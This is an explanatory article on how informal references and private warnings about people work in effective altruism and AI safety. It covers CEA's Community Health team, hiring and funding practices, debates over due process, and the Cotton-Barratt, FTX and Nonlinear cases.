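# Informal references and private warnings about people in AI safety and effective altruism

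## How do informal references and private warnings work, and why are they used?

An informal reference is an opinion of a job or grant applicant that an employer or funder seeks from someone the applicant did not name as a referee, often without the applicant's knowledge. A private warning, or back-channel warning, is a concern about a person that someone raises privately with an employer, funder or event organiser. Both occur in most professions, but they are unusually influential in effective altruism and AI safety, two small, overlapping fields where employers, funders and conference organisers tend to know one another.

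Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. One of its main causes is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, though plenty of people work on AI safety without belonging to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local groups and runs EA Global, the movement's main conference series. It also houses EA Funds, a grantmaker that used to be separate. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave 1 July 2025 as the target date for the merger, and *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's report on that year, describes it as done. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds, told applicants in early 2025 that it expected "the clear majority" of the projects it supports to focus on reducing existential risk from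 AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. So a person seeking a grant for AI safety work may well be applying to an organisation whose staff also handle complaints about people.

A hiring manager or grantmaker may learn what others think of a person by asking around or through talk among acquaintances. Someone may also go to the Community Health team, the CEA staff who take reports of problems in the community, and the team may then advise a decision-maker.

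### Asking around before a hire or a grant

Michelle Hutchinson, who has worked as a hiring manager and sometimes as a grantmaker in effective altruism for over ten years, argued for informal references in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (October 2025). Hutchinson first describes how widely reference practices vary. Large companies and local governments often confirm only that a person held a job and when, which avoids disputes over bad references and stops managers from threatening people with them. Academics write long letters full of comparisons ("the best student I've taught this year"). The hiring manual *Who* recommends phone calls, because referees speak more candidly, and telling candidates that a call to their boss will follow the interview. Some start-up founders advise talking to essentially everyone who has known the candidate at work.

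Hutchinson thinks two things explain most of this variation. One is how much a bad hire harms the organisation. A council can absorb one mediocre employee, but at a start-up, a mediocre early employee may make the difference between success and failure. Hutchinson has usually found start-up advice the most useful for effective altruism organisations, which are also small, young and ambitious.

The other is the size of the field. A recruiter of senior legal executives works with a small pool of specialists and will know people who have worked with any given candidate. Those people have a reason to be honest, because they will deal with the recruiter again and need to keep the recruiter's trust. Hutchinson looks for referees who have worked with both Hutchinson and the applicant, whose enthusiasm is easier to interpret. If Hutchinson already knows how good the referee is at the skill in question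 and how freely they praise people, "she's great" tells Hutchinson much more than it would from a stranger.

The point about trust is weaker in a field this small than in legal recruiting. The referee will meet the recruiter again, but will probably meet the candidate again too, perhaps as a colleague or on the other side of a grant application. That gives the referee a reason to be kind, or at least vague. Referees lean towards candour anyway because the candidate is unlikely to find out what they said, and critics of the practice object to this secrecy.

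Hutchinson acknowledges that people who know a candidate well also tend to have a stake in the outcome, but still wants to hear from them. For example, someone in the same laboratory as a grant applicant probably knows how good the applicant's work is, but also gains if the laboratory wins more grants. Hutchinson suggests judging how serious the conflict of interest is and discounting the opinion accordingly. Hutchinson contrasts this with an organisation that barred departing staff from helping to choose their replacements, which excluded the people who knew most about the job.

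In a comment below Hutchinson's post, an experienced hiring manager agreed that informal references are very useful but reported seeing more and more of them and worried that they bias decisions. The commenter now turns down most requests and usually asks whether the candidate consents. One reason is that a former employer may have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism, and may be unable even to mention it. A suspicious hiring manager could easily mistake a refusal caused by the contract for a bad reference.

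Applicants can also ask around about an employer. Hutchinson suggests they seek candid views of their future manager and colleagues, especially from people who have left and can speak more freely, but thinks few do.

The Centre for Effective Altruism uses a milder version of the practice in its *Funding Approved Organizer* form, on which organisers of local groups apply for money. References are optional. CEA tells applicants that the most useful ones come from people directly involved in effective altruism or nearby communities, especially people whose work and thinking it is likely to know. It may ask referees it already knows for their opinion without notifying the applicant first, but it generally does not do this with those it does not know. Because applicants choose whom to list, these are not informal references in the strict sense, but the reasoning is close to Hutchinson's, that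 a reference is more valuable when it comes from someone you know. EA Funds has used the same wording about preferred referees on its application form, and its managers have asked for names at the first stage without requiring applicants to check with the referees, partly to save applicants the effort. By one applicant's account, a programme in the field asked for a referee whom its organiser knew personally, if possible.

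### Talk among peers

People in a small field learn most of what they know about one another through conversation outside any formal hiring process. A whisper network is a chain of acquaintances who privately and informally warn one another about people. It is fast and free, and it may be the only way to warn a friend about someone without having to prove anything or face that person's anger.

A private warning also loses detail each time it is passed on. Julia Wise, who had handled complaints at CEA since 2016, described an example in *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (August 2022). A grantmaking body had heard reports of misconduct by someone in its field but had only a very vague summary of what had happened. Wise traced the concern to its source, and it "turned out to be more minor" than the summary had made it sound. She got permission to tell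 the grantmakers what the concern was, and later sat in on a call between the person who had raised it and the person it was about.

If nobody had looked for the source, the grantmakers would have had to decide based on the vague version. They could have ignored a possibly serious rumour or turned down an applicant over something small. Members of a whisper network have no way to tell serious rumours from minor ones, because the people at the end of the chain usually cannot question the person who started it.

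### Why have a central point?

The Community Health team exists partly to collect reports that would otherwise stay scattered. Wise and Low, two of its members, explained why on a page last substantially updated in December 2022. If three people each have a problem with the same person and nobody collects their reports, each incident looks like a one-off. Someone who knows about all three can see much more clearly what is going on. The team asks people to report things that seem minor for the same reason. Wise wrote that after a first report, it was possible to listen for similar ones, and that people who had wanted no action over a single incident were sometimes willing to allow some once others came forward.

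Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that one person in fifty causes serious problems, and that a report is ten times as likely about such a person as about anyone else. After one report, the chance that its subject causes serious problems is only about 17%. A second independent report raises it to 67%, and a third to 95%. If a local organiser, an employer and a conference host each held one of these reports, each would be right to hesitate, though anyone who saw all three would have good reason to worry.

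That calculation depends heavily on the reports being independent. If the later reporters are only repeating what they heard from the first, the figure stays at 17%. The same is true if the reporters are three friends who took the same side in a single quarrel. A central team can ask each person what they saw for themselves, which rarely happens in a whisper network. But the team may not always be able to separate first-hand reports from second-hand ones, particularly when the people who report do not want anyone to know that they spoke.

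### What the team does with a report

In 2022, Wise listed the ways the team might respond to behaviour ranging from needless harshness and dishonesty to sexual assault. It might take no action, talk with the person about changing their behaviour, restrict them from CEA events, or inform other effective altruism groups, projects or organisations about the problem. Very rarely, it might warn people publicly.

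What the team could do depended heavily on whether the person who complained allowed Wise to contact the other party. If they did, Wise set out the account and asked what the other party would add. The two typically agreed on the basic events but disagreed about what those events meant. If they refused, Wise had to decide whether to do anything without hearing the other side. The team usually compromised by keeping the accused person out of CEA conferences and recommending against them for some kinds of role, such as community organising. It sometimes also told their local organiser what type of concern had come up. It usually did not recommend against them for writing or research, because those involve less contact with people. Much of the work in AI safety is research, and on Wise's account, a confidential complaint about conduct would not normally have led the team to advise against hiring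 someone as a researcher.

Wise published anonymised summaries of a year's cases, from roughly 2021. Wise gives the total as 19, but the list has 20 cases, none of which ended in a public warning. Two people learned they could not attend at least one CEA conference, and moderators removed a third from a Facebook group. In four cases the team worked with the organisers of a local group on how to handle someone. In another four it took no action or declined to help, once because the accuser seemed more in the wrong than the accused. Many of the rest were handled mainly through conversations, some of which ended in apologies.

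Three of the cases involved funders, and in two of these the team's work eased the funder's concern. One was the vague rumour that Wise traced to its source. In the other, a grantmaker was considering a project that included someone whose past trouble was already public. Wise spoke with that person and then with their manager about what they would do if similar problems came back, found the plan satisfactory, and told the grantmaker so. Wise wrote only that, in the third case, the team advised a funder on a grant that might have posed a reputational risk. In the clearest private warning in the list, Wise wrote to the host of an event about another person involved in it, who appeared to be misrepresenting their accomplishments.

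The team's own account suggests that it spends more time calming things down than blacklisting people. The account covers a single year, which Wise thought "pretty typical". It also includes only cases, so it may leave out times when an employer or funder asked about someone and got a quick answer.

*For Group Organisers*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guide to the team's work, describes an "ask first" list used for such exchanges. If an organiser flagged someone, a team member might seek more information from that person or from people who knew them. The team then added the name to the list if that seemed appropriate, and used the list to notify colleagues or other organisations when an event attendee, job applicant or grant applicant had caused problems before. It also offered to check names against the list for anyone planning activities with minors. The guide is undated but is probably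 from about the middle of 2021, when Catherine Low joined the team, because it describes her as having taken on community health work "in recent months". It is therefore not evidence of how the team works today.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has since changed its public description of the work. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* included "Informing other EA groups, projects, or organizations about the problem" among the examples of how the team handles harm between people. The current version, which dates from 2025 or later, keeps the other examples (listening, talking to the person who caused harm, and restricting them from events) but omits that one. The omission doesn't show that the team has stopped, because both lists give only examples. On the current page, the team still offers, in some circumstances, to pass information to a person or organisation while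 keeping the source anonymous. It also still asks the EA Global admissions staff to turn some people away.

### What funders hear

An EA Funds staff member, replying publicly to criticism of the Community Health team, wrote that the team rarely gives input on grants and that its input is almost always helpful. By this account, the team would typically report that a few people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant and advise against paying that applicant to build a community in person. It would not comment on whether a local group's strategy was weak. EA Funds also asks the team to look at grants that raise concerns about an applicant's behavior toward others.

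A manager of the Community Health team has objected to the suggestion that the team seldom uses the information it holds, saying that this does not match its day-to-day work. Both statements can be true, since a team that advises many organisations could be busy every week while each organisation hears from it only occasionally.

Advising a funder is also hard to distinguish from giving an informal reference. In a comment on Wise's post, a reader quoted a May 2021 email in which Wise wrote that people "do ask me for my impressions of people they're considering funding", so it was hard to keep complaints made to someone at CEA separate from what funders hear. Wise replied that this needed a clearer policy, and could not remember ever telling a funder what a person had said about themselves. Several commenters saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement.

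The bluntest argument for private warnings came from a commenter who recommends grants. Effective altruism has no police or licensing body, and the commenter sees funding as one of its very few means of enforcing basic decency. Most of the others the commenter listed were either softer or much harsher: a stern talk, a ban from a forum or conference, rumours, public accusation, a report to the police. The commenter would feel terrible about repeatedly recommending money for people who turned out to do harm, and betrayed if others had known and stayed silent out of "a confused sense of propriety". The argument has some force, because a funder who asks nobody still makes a decision, and may give a person who mistreats others both a salary and some standing. But it only supports passing on accurate warnings, and it gives funders little help in recognising them.

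### Do references predict anything?

Hutchinson argues from experience, but experiences in the field differ. The hiring manager who commented on the post tentatively observed that organisations with less formal hiring seemed less happy with the people they hired. Nearly all of the commenter's own best hires had come through a well-designed process, and the exceptions were people the commenter had already worked with extensively. Those exceptions fit Hutchinson's view that long acquaintance is informative, but they are little evidence for the value of a second-hand opinion.

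Research on personnel selection suggests that references predict job performance only modestly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between reference checks and later job performance at 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Their figure for work samples, in which candidates do part of the actual job, was 0.54. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the statistical corrections behind many such estimates had been too large, and lowered the figure for work samples to 0.33. Neither review examines informal references separately or concerns effective altruism or AI safety. A well-calibrated opinion from a trusted colleague might predict performance better than an ordinary reference check, as Hutchinson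 believes, or it might only feel more convincing. Both reviews are mainly about job performance, so they offer little help in assessing a warning that someone harasses colleagues.

Organisations in the field would struggle to settle this from their own records, because they never see how the people they rejected would have done. One commenter proposed advancing a few rejected candidates at random to the next round. Another pointed out that people in the community often apply to several similar organisations, so an employer can see how those it rejected do elsewhere. That check works only if the next employer decides independently. If that employer has heard the same unfavourable opinion, the candidate does badly there too, and the opinion looks right even if it was wrong.

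## Are they fair to the person being discussed?

In her 2022 post, Wise described a man she called "Steve", a composite of several real cases. Steve's former partner told Wise he had acted in an intimidating way during an argument. Later, someone from an area where he used to live said he had a bad reputation in several effective altruism groups there because he was pushy. One local person said Steve had pressured them to keep hosting him after they wanted him to leave. None of these people would let Wise tell Steve who they were.

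When Steve applied to EA Global, Wise told him he could not come to CEA events because she had heard multiple concerns about him. He asked for details, and she said she was sorry but did not have permission to share them.

Steve therefore could not say that the argument had gone differently, or that the story about the house was about somebody else. If he told his friends that CEA had barred him for reasons he couldn't guess, they would wonder about him or about CEA, and have no way to find out more.

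It is unclear how often this happens. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Mazzola reported knowing multiple people whose experiences basically matched Steve's. But Wise's list of cases from one year includes only two people she kept out of CEA conferences. She had talked to one about the complaint, and written messages appeared to confirm the complaint. Several people had complained about the other, and Wise doesn't say how much she told that person.

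### Acting on a complaint the accused cannot see

Wise would have preferred to discuss the evidence with Steve, but she acted without doing so because, if the complaints were true, her inaction would harm other people. Those who came to her did not trust Steve, feared retaliation and wanted no part in an ugly public debate. Some institutions, such as universities, let staff break a confidence for the good of the community. Wise refused to do so because it might solve one problem but would make the person who had confided in her, and anyone they talked to, much less willing to report the next one.

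Wise wrote that her restrictions "will be unfair if the concerns are false or overblown", and that even a private recommendation against someone can damage their reputation. She also said that hearing from the accused sometimes changed her understanding a lot. As a compromise, she kept the restrictions few and private. That spares Steve a public scandal if he did nothing wrong, but nobody outside can check whether she was right.

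Wise had written in the post that effective altruism "is not the legal system". In a December 2023 comment, TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer who had criticised an investigation of the organisation Nonlinear, replied that the legal system had good reason to develop due process, chiefly the right to know an accusation and answer it before a decision. TracingWoodgrains argued that a community that acts on accusations it hides from the accused will eventually repeat almost every harm that led courts to adopt those protections. The comment also argued that fear of retribution doesn't show that an accuser is right, because victims, false accusers and people who have put a bad interpretation on something ambiguous all fear it. TracingWoodgrains thought the last case was perhaps the most common.

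A request for secrecy is weak evidence of whether a complaint is true. But courts do sometimes act on one side's account. In much of the United States, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order after hearing only the person who asks for it. The order lasts only a short time, and the other party gets a hearing, often within a few weeks, before the judge decides whether to extend it, whereas Steve never got one.

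The nearest thing to one is the team's willingness to reconsider. In a comment from no later than July 2025, Low wrote that the team regularly admits people to conferences after previously rejecting them, because it has learned something new or because the risk seems lower. Someone in Steve's position would struggle to use this, because he doesn't know what information would help him.

Low also explained why the team sometimes rejects people without asking for their side. It may lack permission to reveal the specifics, or the concern may be so clear or serious that the person's account is unlikely to change the decision. Confidentiality is the better excuse, because when the team is free to ask, asking takes little effort and, by Wise's own account, the answer can change how the situation looks.

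Suppose the team had a rule never to act on a complaint it could not disclose. In one of Wise's cases, a member of a local group reported unwanted touching by another member but did not want that person to know. Wise advised the organiser on the limited steps that confidentiality allowed. Under the rule, the organiser could not have taken even those. The rule would also be hardest on people with little standing, because a newcomer who complains openly about an established researcher may lose a referee or a future employer.

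If the team acts on some secret complaints, a few people who did nothing seriously wrong will be shut out and unable to clear themselves. Others will worry that they are next. Wise's case list mentions someone who had stopped attending a local group, and one reader asked who else had recently stopped going and was now "paranoid this is about them". Wise replied that the person knew about past complaints and that anyone worried should feel free to ask, though asking did not help Steve.

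TracingWoodgrains did not go as far as demanding the strict rule, but wrote that anyone who acts on such accusations at all should do so with "immense restraint and caution". Wise would probably say that her restrictions showed such restraint. How much they hurt is still disputed. Someone with a secure job elsewhere loses little by missing EA Global, but someone trying to enter AI safety might miss the chance to meet a future employer.

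A therapist who has worked with people in the community for years defended the team in *My life would be much harder without the community health team* (2023), arguing that whisper networks would survive without it and that it does not make them worse. In the therapist's view, the team has only slightly more power than any group of people who warn one another, and uses it more fairly. The therapist had seen the team tell people what they had been accused of, unless it had promised anonymity to those who reported them. The team had also warned people making reports that anonymity limits what it can do. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) gives the same warning.

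The therapist refers difficult cases to the team and is grateful for the help, so is likely to view it favourably. The point about whisper networks is still plausible, since people would be unlikely to stop talking about Steve if CEA stopped listening. The claim about power is more doubtful, because local organisers have more reason to defer to CEA than to an acquaintance. For a 2024 event, the team gave the organisers information about an applicant and told them the decision was theirs, but Low conceded it was "very possible" that they had felt pressured anyway.

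### Consent

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow* is Hutchinson's defence of informal references. The hiring manager who replied to it was troubled by the risk of a bad decision, but also by whether candidates would be okay with a reference if they knew someone was collecting it. Often it seems they wouldn't be, and then giving one feels like a breach of their trust.

Hiring managers have even asked the commenter about the commenter's own employees. Those employees had often mentioned that they were looking for another job, but if they hadn't, the request would have revealed it to their boss. An employee could lose a promotion that way and not get the new job either, even if the reference was accurate or glowing.

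The commenter's habit of declining most requests also makes hiring managers a little less likely to misread the silence of a referee bound by a non-disparagement clause. They can infer very little from a refusal if many referees refuse on principle, rather than only when they have something bad to say about the candidate.

However, references are less candid when candidates choose their own referees. Someone who treated junior colleagues badly will not offer their names. Hutchinson's case for asking around depends on hearing from people the candidate might have left out.

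An employer can ask for consent without giving that up entirely. It can tell applicants that it may contact people they did not name, ask whether anyone must not hear about the application yet, and keep what the referees say confidential. The commenter similarly thinks candidates deserve, at a minimum, to know that an employer may gather references from people they didn't list. Some information would still be lost, because a candidate could rule out the one person with something damaging to say. But the employer could ask why, and the candidate might have a good reason, such as that the person is their current manager and does not know about the application.

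Consent is much less useful for warnings about misconduct, because nobody expects a person who harasses colleagues to agree to let them talk about it. The most anyone can offer the accused is to tell them about the concern and listen to their reply.

### How much is one report worth?

Secrecy matters more because private warnings are sometimes wrong. The vague report of misconduct that Wise traced for a funder shows how this can happen without anyone lying. If the funder had relied on the vague version and turned down an application from that person, the applicant would have seen an ordinary rejection and had no reason to question it. Wise also looked into two other complaints on her list, both of abuse, and concluded that neither amounted to abuse, though the behaviour in one was still bad. These three cases out of 20 don't give an error rate, because Wise could check a complaint only when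 she was free to ask questions, and nobody knows how the rest would have turned out.

Some invented numbers show how far a funder should trust a report that nobody has checked. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants have done something serious enough to count against them, and that the funder hears a report about half of those 50 and about a tenth of the other 950. A report is then five times as likely for an applicant who has done something serious as for one who hasn't. But the funder hears about 25 of the first group and 95 of the second, so any one report has only about a 21% chance of being right. If the funder rejects all 120, it wrongly rejects nearly four people for each one it rightly rejects.

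The odds start at 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies them by five, so three reports raise them to 125 to 19, or about 87%. If three acquaintances all relay one person's report, the chance is only about 21%, though the funder may well think it has three sources.

Steve's case is in between. His former partner and the person whose house he stayed in each described their own experience. The remark about his bad reputation was second-hand and may have rested partly on the story about the house. If we count only the two first-hand accounts, the same invented numbers give about 57%, which is enough to worry about but far from proof.

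Hearing from the accused protects innocent people and also helps a funder recognise the people it should worry about. Suppose three quarters of wrongly accused people can give a convincing answer, but only a quarter of those who did what the report describes can. After a single report, a convincing answer would lower the chance that the report is true from 21% to about 8%, and an unconvincing one would raise it to about 44%.

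If there is a 21% chance that someone did it, rejecting them makes sense only if backing a person who did it is nearly four times as bad as turning away a person who didn't. That might well be true for a job supervising teenagers at a camp, but it seems less likely for a grant to someone who will spend six months writing alone. Wise made a similar distinction when she advised against people for community organising but usually not for research.

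### Confiding in someone who advises funders

People who bring a problem to the Community Health team can end up being discussed themselves. Linda Linsefors raised this in December 2022, after quoting Wise's email about giving funders her impressions of people. Wise explained, using made-up examples, that she would not repeat specific facts someone had told her in confidence, such as an addiction or a failure at work. But if a funder asked about that person, she would probably give "some general indication" of how excited she was about their fit for the work. She was not sure she had ever done this based on what people told her about themselves.

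Linsefors was not reassured and did not feel safe talking to someone who was also an evaluator, because reporting a conflict almost always makes everyone involved look at least a little bad, including the person who reports it. Linsefors added that if Wise understood how much funding matters to people in the community, it was deceptive not to make the arrangement public.

It is also hard to keep facts separate from impressions. If Wise knows about the addiction, it may affect her view of the person's fit for the work, and a funder who gets a lukewarm answer cannot tell why. The Centre for Effective Altruism has since promised that, by default, the team will not use unflattering information against someone who volunteers it privately and is its only source. This partly answers the objection, but it does not cover what the other people in a conflict say.

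Some members of the team have also had formal roles at EA Funds. An undated staff page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Catherine Low*, describes Low both as someone to contact about problems in the community and as an adviser to EA Funds. A commenter on *Community Health & Special Projects*, a 2023 update from the team, saw a conflict of interest in such roles. People contact the team when something has gone wrong, so it hears mostly bad things about people, some of them exaggerated or false. The commenter imagined a socially unaware person who makes someone uncomfortable at an event without realising it, and asked whether a grantmaker would later hear about it, believe the worst, and turn down an application that had nothing to do with events. The commenter thought the easiest solution was for team members to give up the advisory roles.

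Another critic described an applicant with a complaint about someone at the fund. The applicant might keep quiet for fear of losing the grant, and a team member who advised the fund would be badly placed to handle the complaint.

An EA Funds staff member defended the arrangement, saying that the advisers were unpaid and mainly passed on concerns about how applicants had treated people. The staff member did not plan to remove them. When the critic spelled out the example, the staff member accepted that an applicant could have such a worry, and that advisers might have a conflict of interest if they thought their own reputations were tied to the fund. The staff member considered both problems weak but agreed to think about how to reduce them. A grant recommender complained that people blame the team for failing to stop harmful behaviour and then want to take away what little power it has.

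This may well be a fair description of how the advisers behaved. But it does little to help someone deciding whether to speak to them, because that person can't see what the advisers tell a fund and has to guess.

Someone who had mentored people in the movement also objected to the team's dealings with community builders, who organise local groups and often depend on grants. The critic claimed to know of at least three cases in which staff had planned to recommend against funding any coordinator for some part of the community, or in which a community builder had felt pushed towards a decision, such as not banning a difficult member, and feared losing a grant by refusing. Community builders did not know whether to treat the staff member as a boss or as a neutral mediator. The critic did not object to warnings about applicants, and even wanted the team to recommend against people on less evidence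 than it did.

The critic also alleged that staff had pressured a community builder to include someone the builder was uncomfortable with. A team member replied that this and two related allegations seemed to refer to a single conflict between two people. The member said the team had talked to several of those affected and found no threats of violence, sexual harassment or other seriously harmful behaviour that would justify the steps the critic wanted, so it had made a judgement call that the critic disagreed with. The critic accepted that the team had made what it thought were the best decisions available.

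Outsiders cannot tell who was right about that conflict, and the team member's reply did not address the confusion over roles. That confusion would be a problem even if the team's advice were always good. It is much harder for a community builder to ignore a mediator's suggestion to give a difficult member another chance if the mediator may also have a say in the builder's salary next year.

EA Funds and the Community Health team have both been part of CEA since summer 2025. In the merger announcement, calebp and colleagues wrote that each fund's managers would keep recommending grants, which CEA would then review, including for legal compliance. They admitted that when projects compete with CEA or criticise it, grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests in ways they could not entirely correct for. An applicant who has complained about CEA's staff has reason to worry about the same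 bias.

The merger also affects what the team may pass on. Low wrote that over a year earlier the team had stopped sharing private information about people with anyone outside CEA. Taken literally, that would have ruled out warnings to EA Funds while it was a separate project. Low did not mention EA Funds, which is now inside CEA. The team might therefore still warn the Long-Term Future Fund about an applicant for AI safety money, although it would no longer warn an independent funder about the same person.

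The merger makes less difference to organisers who received grants directly from CEA, because their funder and mediator already had the same employer. Other applicants who complain about an EA Funds manager now have to complain to that manager's colleagues.

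## What happened when private warnings failed or were made public?

Two disputes in 2023 let outsiders see in unusual detail how private warnings spread. The first was about Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who advised organisations and funders in effective altruism. A woman had reported him to the Community Health team two years earlier, and only a handful of people knew. The second was about Nonlinear, an organisation working on AI safety. Stories about it had circulated privately for more than a year when Ben Pace, who managed an office for people in the field, published them.

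### A report that reached a few people

Cotton-Barratt joined the board of Effective Ventures UK in 2020. CEA was then one of the charity's projects, so he helped oversee the organisation that employed Wise. In 2021 a woman told Wise about Cotton-Barratt's behaviour towards her several years before, including a sexual remark he made while she was staying at his home for a job interview. Wise asked her what she wanted done, then spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues. Cotton-Barratt apologised to the woman, who told Wise she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

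This response handled one person's complaint fairly well but did much less to protect anyone else. Wise then learned of a couple of other situations, some from Cotton-Barratt himself. None seemed as serious on its own, but she later wrote that "they formed a pattern, and I should have taken that pattern more seriously". In late 2022 he told her he had made another woman uncomfortable, and she did not contact that woman.

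A central team is supposed to notice such patterns. Wise had most of the information in this case but underrated it, and almost nobody was in a position to correct her. She had told Toby Ord, who was then on the charity's board, but she approached him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute, and they talked about reducing the risk there. Her manager, who sat on the board of the sister charity Effective Ventures US, knew part of the story, and the rest of the team knew none of it.

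Wise was also a friend of Cotton-Barratt's and told the woman so. They went ahead because they couldn't think of a better option, though the woman thought it unhealthy that people with power were so entangled.

In early February 2023, TIME published the woman's account without naming him. Wise then told both boards. *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* (Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, 2023) announced that he had resigned on 11 February and that an outside law firm would investigate. A reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him or removed him from the board without the article. Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but acknowledged that she might not have.

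The law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, led interviews with Cotton-Barratt, Wise, her manager, Ord and several women. The two boards published their conclusions in January 2024, in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, that this upset several of them, and that in at least one case he kept making unwanted contact after being asked to stop. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards banned him from the charities' activities for two years from his resignation.

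The boards also concluded that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise had no policy on when to alert the boards, few people checked her decisions, and the team did too little to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards had no clear evidence that friendship had biased her, but thought the appearance of bias had undermined the credibility of her work. They considered disciplining team members but decided against it.

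Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions and called the overall impression "broadly accurate", but he disputed some details and was confused by the finding about unwanted contact. He later said he had understood the answer to be a settled no, and had not realised that some of his subsequent comments would come across as continued interest.

Cotton-Barratt's misreadings are a good reason not to rely on his version of events, even if he gave it honestly. In *A statement and an apology* (2023), he wrote that an early draft had described him and the woman in the TIME article discussing "feelings of mutual attraction". When he checked the draft with her, he learned that this had not been her experience. His report to Wise that he had made someone else uncomfortable was therefore a poor substitute for that person's own account. Wise has since said she wishes she had contacted that person. She also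 wishes she had asked the women whether she could get a second opinion or hand the case to a colleague, told Cotton-Barratt more clearly what to change, and raised her concerns earlier with people at CEA and Effective Ventures.

Outsiders can still check very little. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the boards left out much of their evidence to protect the women's anonymity. They advised readers to change their minds less than they would if they had seen that evidence. The regulator's account is also hard to reconcile with the boards' account. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) describes an "isolated serious incident" with no wider problems of a similar kind within the charity, whereas the boards described repeated behaviour towards several women. Perhaps the regulator was counting only what happened inside the charity, or treating one man's conduct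 as one incident. It did agree that the charity needed clearer complaints processes.

After the case, the boards began checking with the Community Health team before appointing new members. Cotton-Barratt joined in 2020 and the first known report came in 2021, so this check would probably not have stopped his appointment, and someone would still have needed to tell the board about him after he joined.

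In a far more expensive case, the warnings did reach people with power. Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, losing more than $8 billion of customers' money. A jury later convicted him of fraud. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reported that at least three people had cautioned the philosopher Will MacAskill about him in 2018 and 2019. People had also warned Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who both came to run large grantmaking programmes. The warnings were about dishonesty, missing business controls and relationships with subordinates. They began in the weeks before an April 2018 revolt at his earlier trading firm, Alameda Research, and continued after it. TIME said leaders played them down as start-up squabbles or one person's word against another's.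 Senior figures debated his place on CEA's board, which he left in 2019, and Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already reported on doubts about him. But in 2022 MacAskill vouched for him to Elon Musk, and Beckstead ran his charitable fund. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an investigation then under way, and Karnofsky did not reply. Nobody claims to have warned of specific crimes. A former Alameda employee pointed out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who left before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it later misused money, and Longterm Wiki reports that a law firm found no evidence that Effective Ventures' leaders knew of the fraud. This is a fair defence against the charge that they should have foreseen the fraud, but a weaker defence of vouching for him, since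 a person can decline to vouch for someone without predicting a fraud.

### Why Pace went public

TracingWoodgrains, the pseudonymous critic of secret accusations, writes in *Effective Aspersions* (2023) that in mid-2022 two former Nonlinear employees began telling people about their time there. They also told CEA, but asked it not to pass their complaints on to Nonlinear, and they were unwilling to write publicly. As the stories spread, some organisations began to restrict Nonlinear's opportunities. CEA, for instance, did not invite it to present at conferences.

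In early 2023, two of Nonlinear's founders applied to visit the Lightcone Offices, which Pace managed. Their listed referees were positive, but someone they had not listed was strongly negative, having heard that former employees felt taken advantage of. This account was vague and second-hand. Pace thought a community would be easy to abuse if it banned people over vague anonymous reports, so he let the founders come and told them about the concern. Then another person at the office told him that two people they knew had had terrible experiences at Nonlinear.

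Pace first drafted a paragraph for the office's internal chat. It said that he had heard anonymous reports, could not vouch for them, and thought it more likely than not that something seriously bad had happened. The person who had raised the concern asked him not to post it, because the former employees might suffer for it. Pace's *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023) describes the same pattern over the next six months. At almost every step he wanted to share what he knew, but somebody gave him what he considered a legitimate reason not to.

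The former employees expected that if readers dismissed a post, Nonlinear would retaliate with private warnings about them, perhaps by advising an employer to fire them or by telling damaging stories in confidence. They would accept a post only if readers were likely to take the accusations seriously, and Pace thought readers would do that only if he could vouch for them. He knew neither side, so he had to investigate, which took him about 320 hours.

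He published on 7 September 2023. Near the top he told readers that much of his information came from a search for negative information about the founders and was not meant to give a balanced picture. A week later he wrote that he was still very unsure who had done what. He said he had wanted people to be able to openly discuss accusations he found credible.

### Nonlinear's answer and the criticism of the method

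Nonlinear replied in December 2023 with a long post and an appendix of about 200 pages. It called the accusations false, misleading or exaggerated, and said it had offered Pace evidence that he refused to look at before publishing. It also said that earlier false rumours had led people to shun the founders and disinvite them from events for a year and a half, while the founders kept their side of the story to themselves.

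The two sides also disagreed about what counts as retaliation. By Nonlinear's own paraphrase, a founder told one of the former employees that she would have to defend herself by telling the truth if the attacks didn't stop, and that this would end the employee's career. The employee took that as a threat. Nonlinear considers it a fair warning to someone who was spreading falsehoods, and complains that people call it brave when someone of lower status shares a bad experience but retaliation when someone of higher status does. Whether the message was fair depends largely on whether the employee's stories were true, which most of the people who had heard them in private couldn't judge.

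In its reply, Nonlinear also published personal information about the two former employees, saying Pace had left it no choice. Anyone considering a complaint about somebody else could see that going public might lead to their own personal information being published.

TracingWoodgrains, an outsider to the community, thought that Nonlinear had answered too slowly and in the wrong tone, but that the community had severely wronged it. The main criticism is that most of the central claims were about situations where only the two employees and the three founders were present. Staff at Lightcone, Pace's organisation, reportedly spent around a thousand hours on the project. They told the founders about it less than a week before a publication date they had already set, then went through the accusations with them in one three-hour call.

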